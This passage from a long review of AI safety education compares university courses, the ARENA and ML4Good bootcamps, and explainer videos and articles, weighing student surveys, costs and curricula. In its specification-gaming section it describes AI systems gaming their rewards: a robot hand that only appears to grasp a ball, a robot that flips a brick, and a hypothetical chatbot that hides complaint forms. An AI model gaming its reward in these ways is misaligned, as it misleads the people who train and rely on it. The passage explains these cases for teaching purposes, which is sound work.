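Some of his students had the same complaint. Several asked for problem sets or more technical lectures, although 28 of the 35 overall ratings in Harvard (2025) were "excellent" or "very good" and the average was well above the department's. Of the 32 who rated the difficulty, ten found the course easy or very easy and none found it very difficult. One student called it "fake, but in an interesting way" and told future students to expect to talk about machine learning without learning more of it. Another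 said that the course had not changed their views but had given them the language to discuss AI safety a little better. Both had got into a course with a demanding entrance assignment, yet they described the shallow understanding that worries critics of the short courses. Others described learning to run experiments as an alignment researcher would. The difference may depend on how much of the optional work they did, since several students said that what you gain from the course depends on the effort you put in.

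Barak also called the course a "tasting menu" because it gave a single lecture to topics that deserved whole courses, such as the economic effects of AI. He was not sure he wanted to change this. Many students told Rinberg that the range of topics helped them see how the field fits together. This is more useful for students who have yet to choose a research topic than for those who already want to work on interpretability and get only one afternoon on it.

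Barak's other concern was his job on OpenAI's alignment team. He knew OpenAI's methods best and found it easiest to get speakers from there, so he made an effort to invite people from elsewhere. Of the eleven guests he named, four worked at OpenAI and another four at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Inviting people from OpenAI's competitors corrects a bias towards OpenAI, but does little to offset the three companies' shared view of the problem.

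One student made this criticism, writing that the course took "current industry work on AI safety as gospel". The student wanted the whole class to argue more, and thought that putting nearly every meeting on YouTube discouraged it. But when Harvard asked students whether they were comfortable expressing views on controversial topics, 27 of 29 agreed. They may still have had too little time to disagree, as Rinberg found fairly strong demand for more time to question the guests. His summary of the comments is less reliable than Harvard's figures, because he had ChatGPT condense answers from 21 of 69 students.

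One reader of Rinberg's post objected more sharply, pointing out that OpenAI wants to build AI capable of improving itself, which the reader considers extremely dangerous. The reader feared that courses like this would neglect such dangers in favour of short-term harms. This criticism is partly unfair, since Barak devoted a whole lecture to self-improving AI and included one of the best-known reports on scheming in his readings. Another reader thought Barak's job was acceptable as long as he told students that many reasonable people consider it irresponsible to work for an AI company. Barak disclosed the conflict of interest in the syllabus and added that he would be just as pleased if his students worked for OpenAI's competitors, a government or a non-profit.

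The course is running again in autumn 2026, with some different speakers. OpenAI's chief economist gave the economics lecture in 2025. The 2026 speakers on the subject are two academics, Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones (Barak, 2026). For the lecture on self-improving AI, Barak invited Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who left OpenAI and has criticised it publicly.

Of the 32 students who answered Harvard's question about their future studies or jobs, 18 said the course had affected their plans "quite a bit" or "very much". But some students were already committed to the field. Jay, who explains in *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction* why he enrolled, was already helping to run Harvard's AI safety student group. A course that admits people partly for their interest will have many students like him, so some of the 18 may have meant only that the course confirmed their existing plans.

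### A course without coding in Japan

Students at Shibaura Institute of Technology in Tokyo can take a course on AI safety without writing any code. In *Beyond Prompting*, Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026) explain that many Japanese courses on AI teach ethics and general literacy, but few teach students to look for specific failures in an AI system and plan how to test for them. They wanted to teach these skills to students with very different backgrounds, including exchange undergraduates, so they left programming out.

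In 2024, 35 students took the course. It fits a normal semester into seven Wednesday mornings of three and a half hours. A typical morning has 100 minutes of lectures or guest talks. Groups then spend an hour on a set topic and half an hour presenting their conclusions and questioning one another. The first two weeks cover machine learning and generative models, including simple problems like overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. Most of the remaining weeks cover alignment, including the distinction between outer and inner alignment from Ngo's syllabus.

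In the fourth week, each group presents a case in which AI can fail, suggests how to test for it and proposes one or two remedies. The final project is a longer version of this. For example, a group might choose a medical chatbot that invents drug doses. The group would have to explain which patients could be harmed, describe a set of test questions, decide how many wrong answers would be too many, and perhaps recommend that a pharmacist check every dose. The exercise is useful and close to what people who test AI systems have to do before they start. But the group does not have to run the test, so it may never find out whether its questions are so easy that every chatbot gets them right.

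Attendance counts for 20% of the grade, the midterm presentation for 30%, and the final presentation and report for 50%. The presentations and report are group work, so a student who contributed little could still pass.

At the end of the course, the university sent students an anonymous questionnaire, and 19 of the 35 replied. Sixteen (84%) were satisfied. Sixteen also said they had at least somewhat achieved each of the three learning goals, which were the fundamentals of machine learning, the range of its applications, and reasoning about ethics and safety. Two said of each goal that they had not achieved it at all.

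These answers measure how much students felt they had learned. Nobody tested them before or after the course. A master's student who already knew machine learning could truthfully report a good grasp of it without having learned anything. Someone who has heard three clear lectures on alignment may feel confident because he has never had to use the ideas on an unfamiliar case, and experiments in other subjects have found that students can feel they are learning more when they are learning less. Another 16 students did not reply. If all of them had achieved the goals, the true share would be 91%, and if none had, it would be 46%.

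Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the survey cannot show that the course caused any gains, and that they did not quiz students before and after it or have the reports marked blind. They still conclude that the order of topics was effective and that the course works as intended for most students. The survey does not support this, since students might have given the same answers after a course in a different order. The survey is better evidence of students' preferences, which included some coding or short demonstrations and fewer guest lectures. The teachers now plan demonstrations of five to eight minutes, a short introduction for students new to machine learning, and tests before and after the course.

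One of the seven groups turned its project into a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Nobody outside the course judged any of its other outcomes. The paper shows that a course without coding can lead to research, but apparently none of the other six groups had a paper pass peer review, and the successful group may have included people who already knew how to write one.

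### Different ideas of the subject

Most courses on AI safety teach how companies train models with human feedback, how this can go wrong, and how researchers try to see what happens inside a network. The Toronto course covered these topics in 2024, and courses at Harvard, Princeton, Massachusetts and Oxford did later. Their teachers disagree about what else the courses should cover.

The Toronto teacher thought alignment needed its own course because AGI adds a risk unlike many familiar harms, which come directly from what people build AI to do. A company that collects data on millions of customers puts their privacy at risk even if its software works perfectly. An AGI might instead pursue goals its makers did not intend. Because such systems did not yet exist, students spent the first half of the course on idealised models, such as an agent that always finds the best plan, and then turned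 to language models. One can state precisely how an idealised agent would behave and check which conclusions change with the assumptions, but real systems may be very different.

Stanford's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence* focuses still more narrowly on making an AI much more intelligent than humans act as its operator intends. The course leaves out malicious use, biased products, misinformation, how to govern a society with such an AI, and how to combine different people's conflicting wishes.

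At the University of Pennsylvania, combining conflicting wishes is the first topic. Roth, in *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, treats training on human feedback as a way of adding up many people's preferences, and a simple example shows why this is difficult. Suppose three users compare three answers from a chatbot, $A$, $B$ and $C$. The first prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$. The second prefers $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$. The third prefers $C$ to $A$ and $A$ to $B$. Two of the three then prefer $A$ to $B$, two prefer $B$ to $C$, and two prefer $C$ to $A$. A company that wants to give each answer a single score $r$ in line with the majority would need

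$$r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A),$$

which is impossible. Every user is consistent, but the company still has to decide whose preferences matter more. For an AI with one operator, the problem does not arise and Stanford can reasonably ignore it. A company with millions of customers cannot.

Princeton's *COS 598A* (Henderson, 2025) covers far more law and politics than Stanford's course, with readings on antitrust, employment law, and who should pay when an AI system causes damage. Students from the two courses will share some technical vocabulary but have very different ideas of what a safety researcher does.

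Other teachers start from their own research methods. Niekum (2026) spends much of the first half of *CS 690S*, a spring 2026 course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, on how a machine can learn from people what they want, such as by copying their actions or working out which goal would explain them. Niekum deliberately does not commit to one definition of alignment, and the lecture on AI risks comes only in April, two and a half months in. The Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026), a Toronto course that students elsewhere can join online, presents the field as a source of open mathematical problems, with weeks on the theory of deep learning, game theory and models of agency. Wang (2025) devotes one of the three parts of *Safety in Generative AI*, a course at the University of California, San Diego, to watermarking, which marks AI-generated text or images so that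 people can identify them.

Some of this variety is healthy, because researchers have not settled which approach will work. But an employer or fellowship mentor can learn very little from a course title. Someone who has completed "AI Alignment" at Massachusetts will know a lot about how AI systems can learn goals from demonstrations. *AI Safety* (Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping, 2026) describes the Tübingen course of the same name as a comprehensive introduction focused on language models and AI agents, so someone who has completed it will probably know more about the systems that companies now sell.

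### How teachers assess their students

Nearly all these courses require a project, but they differ in what else a student has to do to get a good grade.

| Course | What counts |
|---|---|
| Harvard, Barak | A reproduction of a published result, then a final paper and poster |
| Shibaura, Tan and colleagues | Attendance 20%, group midterm 30%, group presentation and report 50% |
| Princeton, Henderson | Debates 35%, participation 15%, project 50% |
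| Massachusetts, Niekum | Written critiques 20%, programming 20%, quizzes 20%, project 40% |
| Fields Institute | Final project only |
| Stanford, superintelligence course | An opinion, review or research paper |

Princeton's debates address the complaint that Harvard students had too little time to question research. One student presents a paper in eight minutes, two criticise it as conference reviewers would, and two defend it. Critics have to say which experiment is missing, not just call the experiments unconvincing. The audience scores the paper before and after the debate, so students can see whether the arguments changed anyone's mind. A changed score could mean that somebody found a real flaw or only that one side spoke well, but the first score at least makes students form an opinion before they hear anyone else's.

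Niekum makes it harder for students to hand in work they do not understand. Before each class, students write a critique of the readings that names a strength, a weakness and an idea for further work. They can use AI for everything except frequent short quizzes in class, which should be easy for anyone who did the assignments without relying on AI too much. The quizzes are a good idea, but they carry little weight. A student who used AI to get full marks on everything else and failed every quiz would finish with 80%, a B minus. UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025) also has a closed-book quiz near the end.

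Oxford's course is the closest in length to BlueDot's technical course, as both take about 30 hours. *AI Safety and Alignment* (Barez, 2025) spreads its lectures, labs and guest talks over five days in October. The morning lectures are for all Oxford students, but the afternoon labs are only for students at one of the university's doctoral training centres. On the first afternoon, they make an agent learn the wrong goal in a simple grid world, much like the experiment Ngo suggested in his syllabus. Later they try training with human feedback and alter a language model's internal activity to see which parts affect its answer. To pass, they must write 1,500 words on one way alignment can fail and take part in the labs, whereas BlueDot's course does not require any experiments.

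### What students gain and how long it takes

A semester-long course takes much more time than BlueDot's. Harvard's 13 lectures total about 36 hours, and students reported spending an average of five and a half hours a week on other work. That makes more than 100 hours, over three times as long as BlueDot's course. Tübingen's course has two hours of lectures and two of exercises each week, and its six credits represent at least 150 hours of work by the usual European standard.

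Prerequisites also help, because if everyone can already train a neural network, the teacher can set an experiment in the first week. Grades should make students do the work, but only if the teacher checks it. Rinberg says he and his colleagues enforced the reading only lightly, and one student complained that more than 150 pages of reading made people start skimming early. Harvard's students also rated the feedback on their work slightly below the department's average, and nine of 32 called it fair or unsatisfactory. A small BlueDot group with a good facilitator might well have given them more feedback.

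For aspiring researchers, the biggest advantage is probably contact with possible supervisors. A professor who has read a student's project can invite her to continue it, write her a reference or take her on as a PhD student. Niekum encourages students to connect the project with their existing research. At Harvard, 26 of 30 students rated the course very good or excellent at pointing them towards a dissertation topic or a research lab. Ruth can watch Harvard's lectures online and try the experiments at home, but no professor will get to know her work that way.

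This route is slow. Ruth would have to get into a university, and a PhD would take her about another five years. That is reasonable for someone who thinks human researchers will still be needed in the 2030s. Someone who expects them to matter for only a few more years would do better to spend that time in a fellowship. Undergraduates and PhD students whose university already offers such a course don't have to choose, because they can take it alongside their other work.

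University courses can add new material quickly. Barak added papers from the same week, and some topics in his syllabus were still undecided when the semester began. This flexibility had drawbacks for his students. The projects were not on the original syllabus, and students learned the details of the final one only about a month before it was due. They also had to follow the course across Slack, Perusall, Google Forms and a separate website. Niekum's schedule had a date and a title for every class, which makes planning easier but makes it harder to respond to surprising results during the semester.

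Offering the courses to more people is harder. Harvard had about one place for every four people who expressed interest, and the Fields Institute limits its course to 60. A new course needs a professor who knows the subject and wants to teach it, as well as assistants with time to spare. One of Barak's students thought Rinberg had devised nearly all the assignments while the rest of the staff paid little attention. In reply to Rinberg's post, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving said the organisation might help with administrative costs if professors or graduate students wanted to run a version elsewhere. Supplying the professors would be harder. One reader of the post thought that the academics most worried about AI were the least likely to get to teach such a course, because computer science departments tend not to select them.

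## Coding bootcamps: ARENA and ML4Good

Someone who cannot spend a semester at Harvard or Tübingen can get some of the same practice at a bootcamp, where participants write and run programs for most of the day. A student can read about transformers for a week and wrongly believe they understand them, because reading never requires them to apply their ideas. If they build a transformer based on a wrong idea, the program will often crash or produce nonsense.

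Some mistakes are harder to notice because they make the results look good. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. If a student forgets to hide the later words during training, the model can copy the answer, and its error falls almost to zero. The program runs without errors, but the model is useless for writing new text. Someone who has lost an afternoon to this mistake will be suspicious the next time a result looks too good, and that habit is difficult to learn from a book.

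### ARENA's five weeks

The eighth ARENA cohort met from late May to late June 2026 at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office where many people work on AI safety. The day starts with a lecture. Participants then work through exercises in pairs and use Slack to call a teaching assistant when they get stuck. Every evening they fill in a two-minute form, and an algorithm uses their answers to pair them with people they work well with. ARENA invites at least two speakers a week from organizations like Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute.

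The first week is optional, but all but two participants took it. It covers PyTorch, a Python library for building neural networks, and backpropagation, the method for calculating how changing each number in a network would change its error.

The second week covers transformers and mechanistic interpretability. Participants reproduce results from well-known papers and learn techniques such as linear probes, which are simple classifiers used to check whether a model's internal activity contains a particular piece of information.

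In the third week they study reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. They write agents for simple environments using deep Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will bring, and PPO, a more stable relative of the policy-gradient method from Barak's course. They then use PPO to train a language model on human feedback.

The fourth week covers evaluations, which test what AI models can do and how they behave. Participants choose a threat to test for, have a language model write the questions, and build an AI agent to test. They also study AI control. In the last week they do their own project, listen to careers talks and speak to former participants who now work in the field.

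ARENA's curriculum has changed a lot. The second cohort's course lasted six weeks and had a unit on training large models but none on evaluations. Early in 2026, ARENA added five sets of exercises on subjects such as emergent misalignment and how to interpret models that reason before they answer. Each set takes one or two days, so a participant cannot complete the whole curriculum in the current five weeks.

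### Finding an induction head

Participants build GPT-2, a language model from 2019, from scratch. One said the day felt like learning months of work in a few hours. They also look for induction heads, parts of a transformer that help it continue a pattern from earlier in its input.

GPT-2 represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. Its attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. To decide how much the token at $t$ should take from the token at $s$, a head multiplies each by a matrix it has learned, $W_Q$ or $W_K$, and computes a score:

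$$z_{ts} = \frac{(W_Q x_t)\cdot(W_K x_s)}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Here $d$ is the length of the two lists after the multiplication. The head then turns its scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$a_{ts} = \frac{e^{z_{ts}}}{\sum_{u \le t} e^{z_{tu}}}.$$

The sum stops at $t$, which excludes later tokens. The head takes a weighted average of information from the remaining tokens and adds the result to $x_t$. Ruth can write this in a few dozen lines of code. To check the finished model, she loads GPT-2's published weights into it and compares its predictions with the original's.

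She then gives the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. Nobody could predict the first 50, but GPT-2 predicts the second copy much better, so some part of it must be looking back. Suppose the list contains "lamp river coin". When the model reaches "lamp" for the second time, at position $t$, it needs to find the word that came after "lamp" before. The first "lamp" was at $t-50$, so "river" was at $t-49$. For every head, Ruth computes the average weight on that position throughout the second copy:

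$$I = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{t=51}^{100} a_{t,\,t-49}.$$

A head that spread its attention evenly would get about 0.014, while an induction head gets far more. At position 75, for example, a head that gives "river" a score of 6 and the other 74 tokens a score of 0 puts about 85% of its attention on "river". Only a handful of the 144 heads in the smallest version of GPT-2 stand out in this way.

Ruth also has to explain how the head finds "river", since the word itself has nothing to do with lamps. A head in an earlier layer has added information to each token about which token came before it. The induction head uses this information to find the token that came after "lamp", so it needs at least one layer of attention before its own.

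A head can attend to a token and do nothing useful with it, so a high score alone isn't proof. Ruth therefore switches off the high-scoring heads and checks whether the model gets worse at predicting the second copy. She should switch them off together, because if she removes only one, the others may compensate. She should also compare the damage with the effect of removing the same number of other heads.

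If she had written $t-50$ instead of $t-49$, the program would still have run and might have found some high-scoring heads. But those heads would have attended to the earlier "lamp", which does not indicate what comes next. Someone who has only read the definition of an induction head could easily make this mistake and never notice.

By the end, Ruth can build a small transformer, look inside it, and test a claim about what one of its parts does. She can study other behaviour the same way if she can think of an input that isolates it.

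### What participants say they learned

ARENA tests applicants' programming before it admits them, but it relies on participants' own ratings to measure what they learn. All 26 people who finished the eighth course rated themselves out of 10 before it began and on the last day. They also estimated how long they would have needed to reach the same level alone.

| Week | Whole subject, before and after | One skill, before and after | Time to learn it alone |
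|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 5.7 to 8.0 | Using PyTorch: 4.3 to 7.0 | 2.6 weeks |
| Transformers and interpretability | 3.7 to 6.3 | Finding which parts of a model do a task: 4.3 to 7.9 | 2.4 weeks |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 to 6.0 | Building a PPO agent: 2.9 to 7.6 | 3.3 weeks |
| Evaluations | 3.7 to 7.3 | Building a language-model agent: 4.5 to 8.3 | 1.3 weeks |

In the last three weeks, people became more confident about the things they had built than about the subject as a whole. This is sensible, because someone who has built one PPO agent with an assistant nearby knows how to build one but still has most of reinforcement learning to learn.

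Like the survey at Shibaura, these ratings measure how much people felt they had learned. ARENA tried to account for misjudgements by asking participants at the end whether their first ratings had been accurate. Most thought so, but a sizeable minority said they had underestimated themselves, so their gains would look too large. Two said they had overestimated themselves. ARENA could get better evidence by giving everyone an hour-long problem to solve without help at the start of the course and a similar one at the end.

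Satisfaction ratings are even less informative. The eighth cohort rated its enjoyment at 8.8 out of 10, down from 9.7 for the seventh, although both reported a three-point gain in reinforcement learning. The eighth cohort slept without air conditioning during heatwaves, travelled 40 minutes to the office, and worked in a space that some found too crowded. Around ten people also criticised the lectures, most often because they felt rushed.

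Participants estimated that they learned in four weeks what would have taken them 9.6 weeks alone. But one said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to learn the material at all. ARENA agrees and gives this as a reason to expand. If so, some participants would never have finished the exercises alone, and the estimate of time saved is too low. However, a few friends could get some of the same structure for almost nothing by meeting every evening to work through the public curriculum.

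### Who gets in and who gets a job

ARENA is no longer a natural second step for someone like Ruth. Its eighth course received 571 applications, up from about 370 for the seventh. ARENA reports making both 30 and 35 offers, but only 35 fits its other figures, since eight people could not come and 27 started. It therefore accepted 6% of applicants, close to the rate at MATS. Twelve of the 26 who finished had a PhD or were doing one, and eight already had experience in AI safety. Some had done a research fellowship first.

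At the end of the course, six of the 26 participants had full-time jobs in AI safety that would start within four months. ARENA says all six had their offers before the course began, so the course cannot have helped them get those jobs. Another six were being considered for jobs, eight were applying and five planned to apply. Two of the six under consideration said they were being considered because they were at ARENA. ARENA calls these two "counterfactual placements", which is premature because neither had been hired.

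A survey on the last day is too early to measure careers. According to ARENA (2025), people from earlier cohorts have gone on to MATS, the UK AI Security Institute and testing organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. This shows that good employers want people who have taken the course, but ARENA selects so strictly that they might have wanted many of them anyway.

### What ARENA costs

ARENA's funding gives a rough idea of the cost per person. Open Philanthropy's (now Coefficient Giving's) *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) announced a grant of £245,895. If that paid for the fourth cohort, which according to ARENA had 33 people in person, it comes to about £7,450 each. The next grant, in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025), was £817,200. If that paid only for ARENA's fifth, sixth and seventh cohorts, which had 28, 27 and 29 participants,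 it comes to about £9,700 each.

This is a lot of money to save someone five or six weeks. For $12,000, or roughly £9,000, a funder could pay Ruth the $1,250 a week that MATS fellows receive while she studied the curriculum alone for 9.6 weeks. ARENA's price therefore makes most sense if the other participants, the teaching assistants and the contacts lead people to do something they would not have done alone. Participants seem to value these things. They rated being in the London office at 9.4 out of 10, and many said they learned most about the field over lunch and dinner.

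### Eight days at ML4Good

ML4Good began in 2022 as a project of the French group EffiSciences. Its founder tried hackathons, talks, online courses and a bootcamp, and decided that the bootcamp was the cheapest way to get people to commit to AI safety full time. ML4Good (2026) advertised four eight-day European camps for the summer and autumn, each with about 20 participants who live together. Two are for people with some technical background, and two are for people who want to work in governance, strategy, operations or media. ML4Good provides teaching, accommodation and meals, but participants pay for travel unless they cannot afford it.

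An ML4Good organiser said in an interview that a camp typically gets 130 to 150 applications. Staff interview about 40 people for 15 minutes each and accept about 20. They added the interviews because language models had made it harder to judge written applications, especially whether the applicant was motivated. ML4Good cares more about what applicants intend to do than about their technical skills. It also asks them to do 10 to 20 hours of preparation.

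The technical camps use some of ARENA's exercises and give an overview of the field and of AI policy. According to the organiser, about 40% of the governance curriculum comes from the technical one. The days are long, and *Reflections on ML4Good*, a participant's account, warns that there is no weekend.

A project manager with no background in machine learning attended a 2026 camp in Lyon. He learned how companies train language models, how researchers test them, and what the main American and European laws require. He said this gave him enough vocabulary to follow the rest of the field, but that nobody should expect to leave able to do alignment research. He spent his project time applying for fellowships. The camp may be a good use of a week for someone who wants to work on AI policy. At ARENA, by contrast, participants would have spent the same time getting code to run.

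The average ML4Good camp costs about €30,000, or €1,500 for each of 20 participants. One cost as little as €22,000, or €1,100 per participant, and another cost €40,000 for 26 people, or about €1,540 each. The largest expense is staff, including teachers and a cook, followed by the venue. These figures may leave out the two full-time employees who organised the camps. If their combined salaries were €100,000 a year, including them would add about €400 per participant across the 12 camps planned for the year of the interview.

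ARENA costs around six or seven times as much per participant as ML4Good, but it lasts much longer and pays for accommodation in London. ML4Good is meant to get people who are already interested to commit to the field, while ARENA is meant to make better engineers of people who have usually committed already. Nobody knows how many people either programme changes, so cost per participant can't show which is the better use of money.

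### ML4Good's impact assessment

ML4Good published an impact assessment in 2026, after an outside audit criticised how little evidence training programmes publish. It had previously used the assessment only to apply for funding. The assessment includes the survey's response rate, an attempt to estimate how non-respondents had done, the full cost per successful outcome, and a statement of its weaknesses.

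Missing survey replies make the cost per job uncertain. Suppose, using invented figures, that ML4Good spent €300,000 on 200 participants, 100 answered the survey, and 30 of those had found a job in AI safety. If the people who didn't reply did equally well, the camps produced 60 jobs at €5,000 each. If none of them found such a job, the camps produced 30 jobs at €10,000 each. The true cost is probably in between, because people with good news are more likely to answer.

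ML4Good chose its outcome measures before surveying its alumni, so it could not pick the most flattering ones after seeing the answers. But the camps had already taken place by then, and staff may have known roughly how some participants were doing.

The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. If two-thirds of the people in the example would have found their jobs without the camp, each additional job cost three times as much, between €15,000 and €30,000. ML4Good acknowledges the gap and aims to include a comparison for its next cohort, such as a follow-up of rejected applicants. It rejects about 20 people per camp after interviewing them, so it would have plenty of people to ask.

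Someone who has rated many applicants for ML4Good doubts that a follow-up comparing the weakest people admitted with the strongest people rejected would measure what matters most, though he still thinks it is worth doing. He thinks a camp exists mainly for its best three participants, who may achieve more than the rest combined, and that no rejected applicant resembles them. This is a fair objection, but the best three are also the most likely to have entered the field without ML4Good.

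### Exercises with known answers

When Ruth looks for an induction head, somebody else has already done the hardest part. They chose the question, knew it had an answer, and thought of repeating random tokens to reveal it. If her result is wrong, she knows the mistake is hers. Suppose she later wants to know why a model mixes up two people's names in long documents. There may be no single head responsible. After two weeks without a result, she has to judge whether her code is wrong, her idea is wrong, or the question is not worth more time, and she cannot learn to do this from exercises that come with solutions.

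The evaluations week at ARENA comes closest to this kind of work, and participants liked it least, with only one of the 26 naming it as their favourite part. They complained that they could not easily tell whether they were on the right track, and some wanted to know what makes one test of a model better than another. They were reacting partly to exercises that were less polished than the others and partly to the research itself, since people who design new tests for a living often can't tell whether a test is any good either.

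The final project is participants' main chance to practise open research. It lasts five days, and careers advice takes up some of that time. Several people in the eighth cohort wanted more time for the project. The hackathon gave them another chance to run a small project, and they liked having both.

After its seventh course, ARENA claimed that the interpretability week had turned beginners into "competent practitioners capable of contributing to interpretability research". It based this on participants rating themselves 7.0 out of 10, but a week of exercises is very little preparation for research. In the eighth cohort, some participants reported getting through only about half of that week's material. ARENA says it is considering improvements, and may let participants book time with a teaching assistant or hold group sessions in the afternoon. This should help people finish the exercises,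 but a longer project would better prepare them for open research questions.

### What to practise by hand

A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs on its own, can do most of the induction-head exercise in minutes. Ruth would learn little from watching it, but once she is a researcher she would waste a lot of time if she wrote every line herself. Working with coding agents was among the subjects that people in the eighth cohort most often asked ARENA to add, and ARENA says it will weigh the request against its other plans.

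It is probably best to practise by hand the code where a mistake still gives a believable result. If an agent's code fails to hide the later words, or measures attention at $t-50$, it will still look tidy and run without errors. Ruth is much more likely to catch this if she has written that part herself at least once. She gains far less from writing code that loads data or draws graphs. ARENA could also give participants an agent's finished program with one such mistake and ask them to find it.

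AI agents also make ARENA's surveys harder to interpret. A participant who gives 8 out of 10 for confidence in building a PPO agent may mean with an AI system's help or without it. The seventh cohort's admission coding test resembled the short puzzles on LeetCode, a site for practising programming interviews, and AI models solve these easily. The interviews that follow the test therefore matter more than they used to.

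Who gains most from a bootcamp may also change. A physicist can now get much of the code from an agent and mainly needs to learn to check it. A programmer like Ruth needs practice choosing questions and deciding when to drop them, and ARENA leaves only the final week for that.

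## Explainers: videos, websites and textbooks

Explainers introduce AI safety to people who do not yet know it. A successful video can reach millions of them at almost no extra cost per person, whereas ARENA teaches about 30 people at a time and ML4Good about 20. Explainers are the easiest way into AI safety because they have no admissions test and viewers can give up halfway without anyone noticing. They are also hard to evaluate, because their makers rarely find out who watched or what anyone remembered.

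### What different explainers ask of people

Robert Miles has been explaining AI safety on YouTube for about ten years, mostly by talking to the camera. According to the podcast episode *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles (YouTube host)* (2024), his channel had 145,000 subscribers in March 2024, and his most popular video had about 600,000 views. He covers the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal, as well as inner misalignment and instrumental convergence, which were also in the second week of Ngo's course. His viewers have to follow an argument, so a programmer who likes puzzles will probably get more out of his videos than someone who is only mildly curious.

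80,000 Hours started the video channel AI in Context in July 2025. In *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, Chana Messinger and Aric Floyd said they wanted to inform, entertain and energise people. Floyd, a former actor, presents the videos, and a professional film crew shoots them. The first video dramatises AI 2027, a scenario of how AI might develop over a few years. The second is about Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, calling itself MechaHitler. Viewers can follow both as stories without knowing anything about machine learning.

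The team had expected the first video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. By December 2025 it had 8.9 million, and the second had 2.7 million. In 2026, 80,000 Hours reported that they had passed 10 million and 3 million. It also released a third video, based on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The team felt that the first two had addressed their main message only indirectly, and wanted the third to go through a whole argument for why people could lose control of AI. One viewer thought it might be too technical for a general audience, and another could not tell why the AI in the story acted as it did.

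Written explainers suit people who want to go at their own pace. AISafety.info is a question-and-answer site, most useful to someone who already has a question. The AI Safety Atlas and the Center for AI Safety's textbook are free, but reading a textbook takes far longer than watching a video. Readers can go back over the difficult parts, which few people do with a video.

Text is also easier to keep up to date. An editor can correct a web page in minutes, whereas AI in Context takes nine to eleven weeks to make a video. Outlining and writing the script take three to four of those weeks, and one round of editing can produce more than 200 comments. Technical advisers check the video before its release, but afterwards the team mostly changes the packaging. 80,000 Hours' *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* describes how the team makes dozens of thumbnails for each video, most of them after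 launch. The new thumbnails bring in more viewers but leave the video itself unchanged.

### Specification gaming in pictures and in text

Specification gaming happens when an AI system does what its designers literally asked for without achieving what they wanted, as the robot in Ngo's course did when it wandered around a maze collecting points. The idea is simple enough to explain in a few minutes, so it is a good test of what different explainers can teach.

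Rational Animations' *Specification gaming* (2023) is an animated video narrated by Miles. One of its examples is a simulated robot hand that was trained with human feedback to grasp a ball but instead learned to look as if it were grasping it. People watched recordings of the hand and rewarded it when it seemed to succeed. The video first shows the hand apparently holding the ball, before Miles points out that the hand is between the ball and the camera.

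This works very well on video because viewers make the same mistake as the people who trained the robot, whereas a written description has to reveal the trick. But viewers who enjoy the surprise may not ask why training produced the trick, and the video keeps playing whether or not they have understood.

DeepMind (2020) explained the same idea in a web article. It starts with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat, and with a student who copies someone else's homework. The student is a familiar but slightly misleading example, because he knows what the teacher wanted. The robot hand only has to repeat whatever earned a reward, and need not have any idea what its designers wanted.

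Another of the article's examples makes it easier to work out what went wrong. Designers wanted a robot to put one LEGO brick on top of another, and rewarded it for the height of the first brick's underside. The robot flipped the first brick over instead of stacking it. If both bricks have height $h$ and we ignore the studs, the rewards are as follows.

| Where the first brick ends up | Height of its underside |
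|---|---|
| On the table, right way up | $0$ |
| On the table, upside down | $h$ |
| On the other brick, right way up | $h$ |
| On the other brick, upside down | $2h$ |

Turning the brick over earns the same reward as stacking it properly and is much easier. The table also shows that the robot did not find the highest reward. A reader of *Specification gaming*, the version of DeepMind's article on the forum LessWrong, asked why the robot had not put the brick upside down on top of the other one. He suspected that this took too much effort compared with turning it over. He is probably right, since a robot that learns by trial and error will turn a brick over by accident long before it manages to stack one upside down. The same reader had to reread the sentence about the brick's "bottom" to understand the example, which a short animation would have made clear immediately.

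Other introductions use examples from games. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a paper from a Georgetown University research centre, describes a boat in a racing game that circles in a harbour collecting points, repeatedly sets itself on fire, and never finishes the race. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois describe a pinball player that gets the ball onto a scoring switch and then nudges the table forever. These examples are memorable and require no background, but a newcomer who has seen only examples like these could easily conclude that the problem is confined to games and that a sensible designer would spot it in time. BlueDot's opening unit on commercial language models should help prevent this.

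After any of these explainers, Ruth should be able to say what specification gaming is and give an example. A new case would test whether she can apply the idea. Suppose a company trains a customer-service chatbot by rewarding it whenever a conversation ends without a complaint. Ruth should predict that the chatbot might learn to hide the complaints form, or to promise refunds that the company will never pay. She should then suggest a better reward and look for the loophole in that one. For example, if the company rewards high satisfaction scores, the chatbot may learn to ask for a score only when the customer sounds pleased.

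A textbook has room for the table of rewards and exercises like this one, with model answers at the back. A video can include the question, but most people will keep watching instead of pausing to answer it. Ruth can't find out from either whether her own loophole would work, so she would still need a teacher to ask or a robot to test it on.

### Minutes of attention per dollar

The most thorough attempt to compare AI safety videos is from September 2025. Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, estimated how much viewing each channel had produced for its money, adjusted for who was watching and what they were watching. Their formula can be written as

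$$E=\frac{V\times L\times w\times Q_a\times Q_f\times Q_m}{C}.$$

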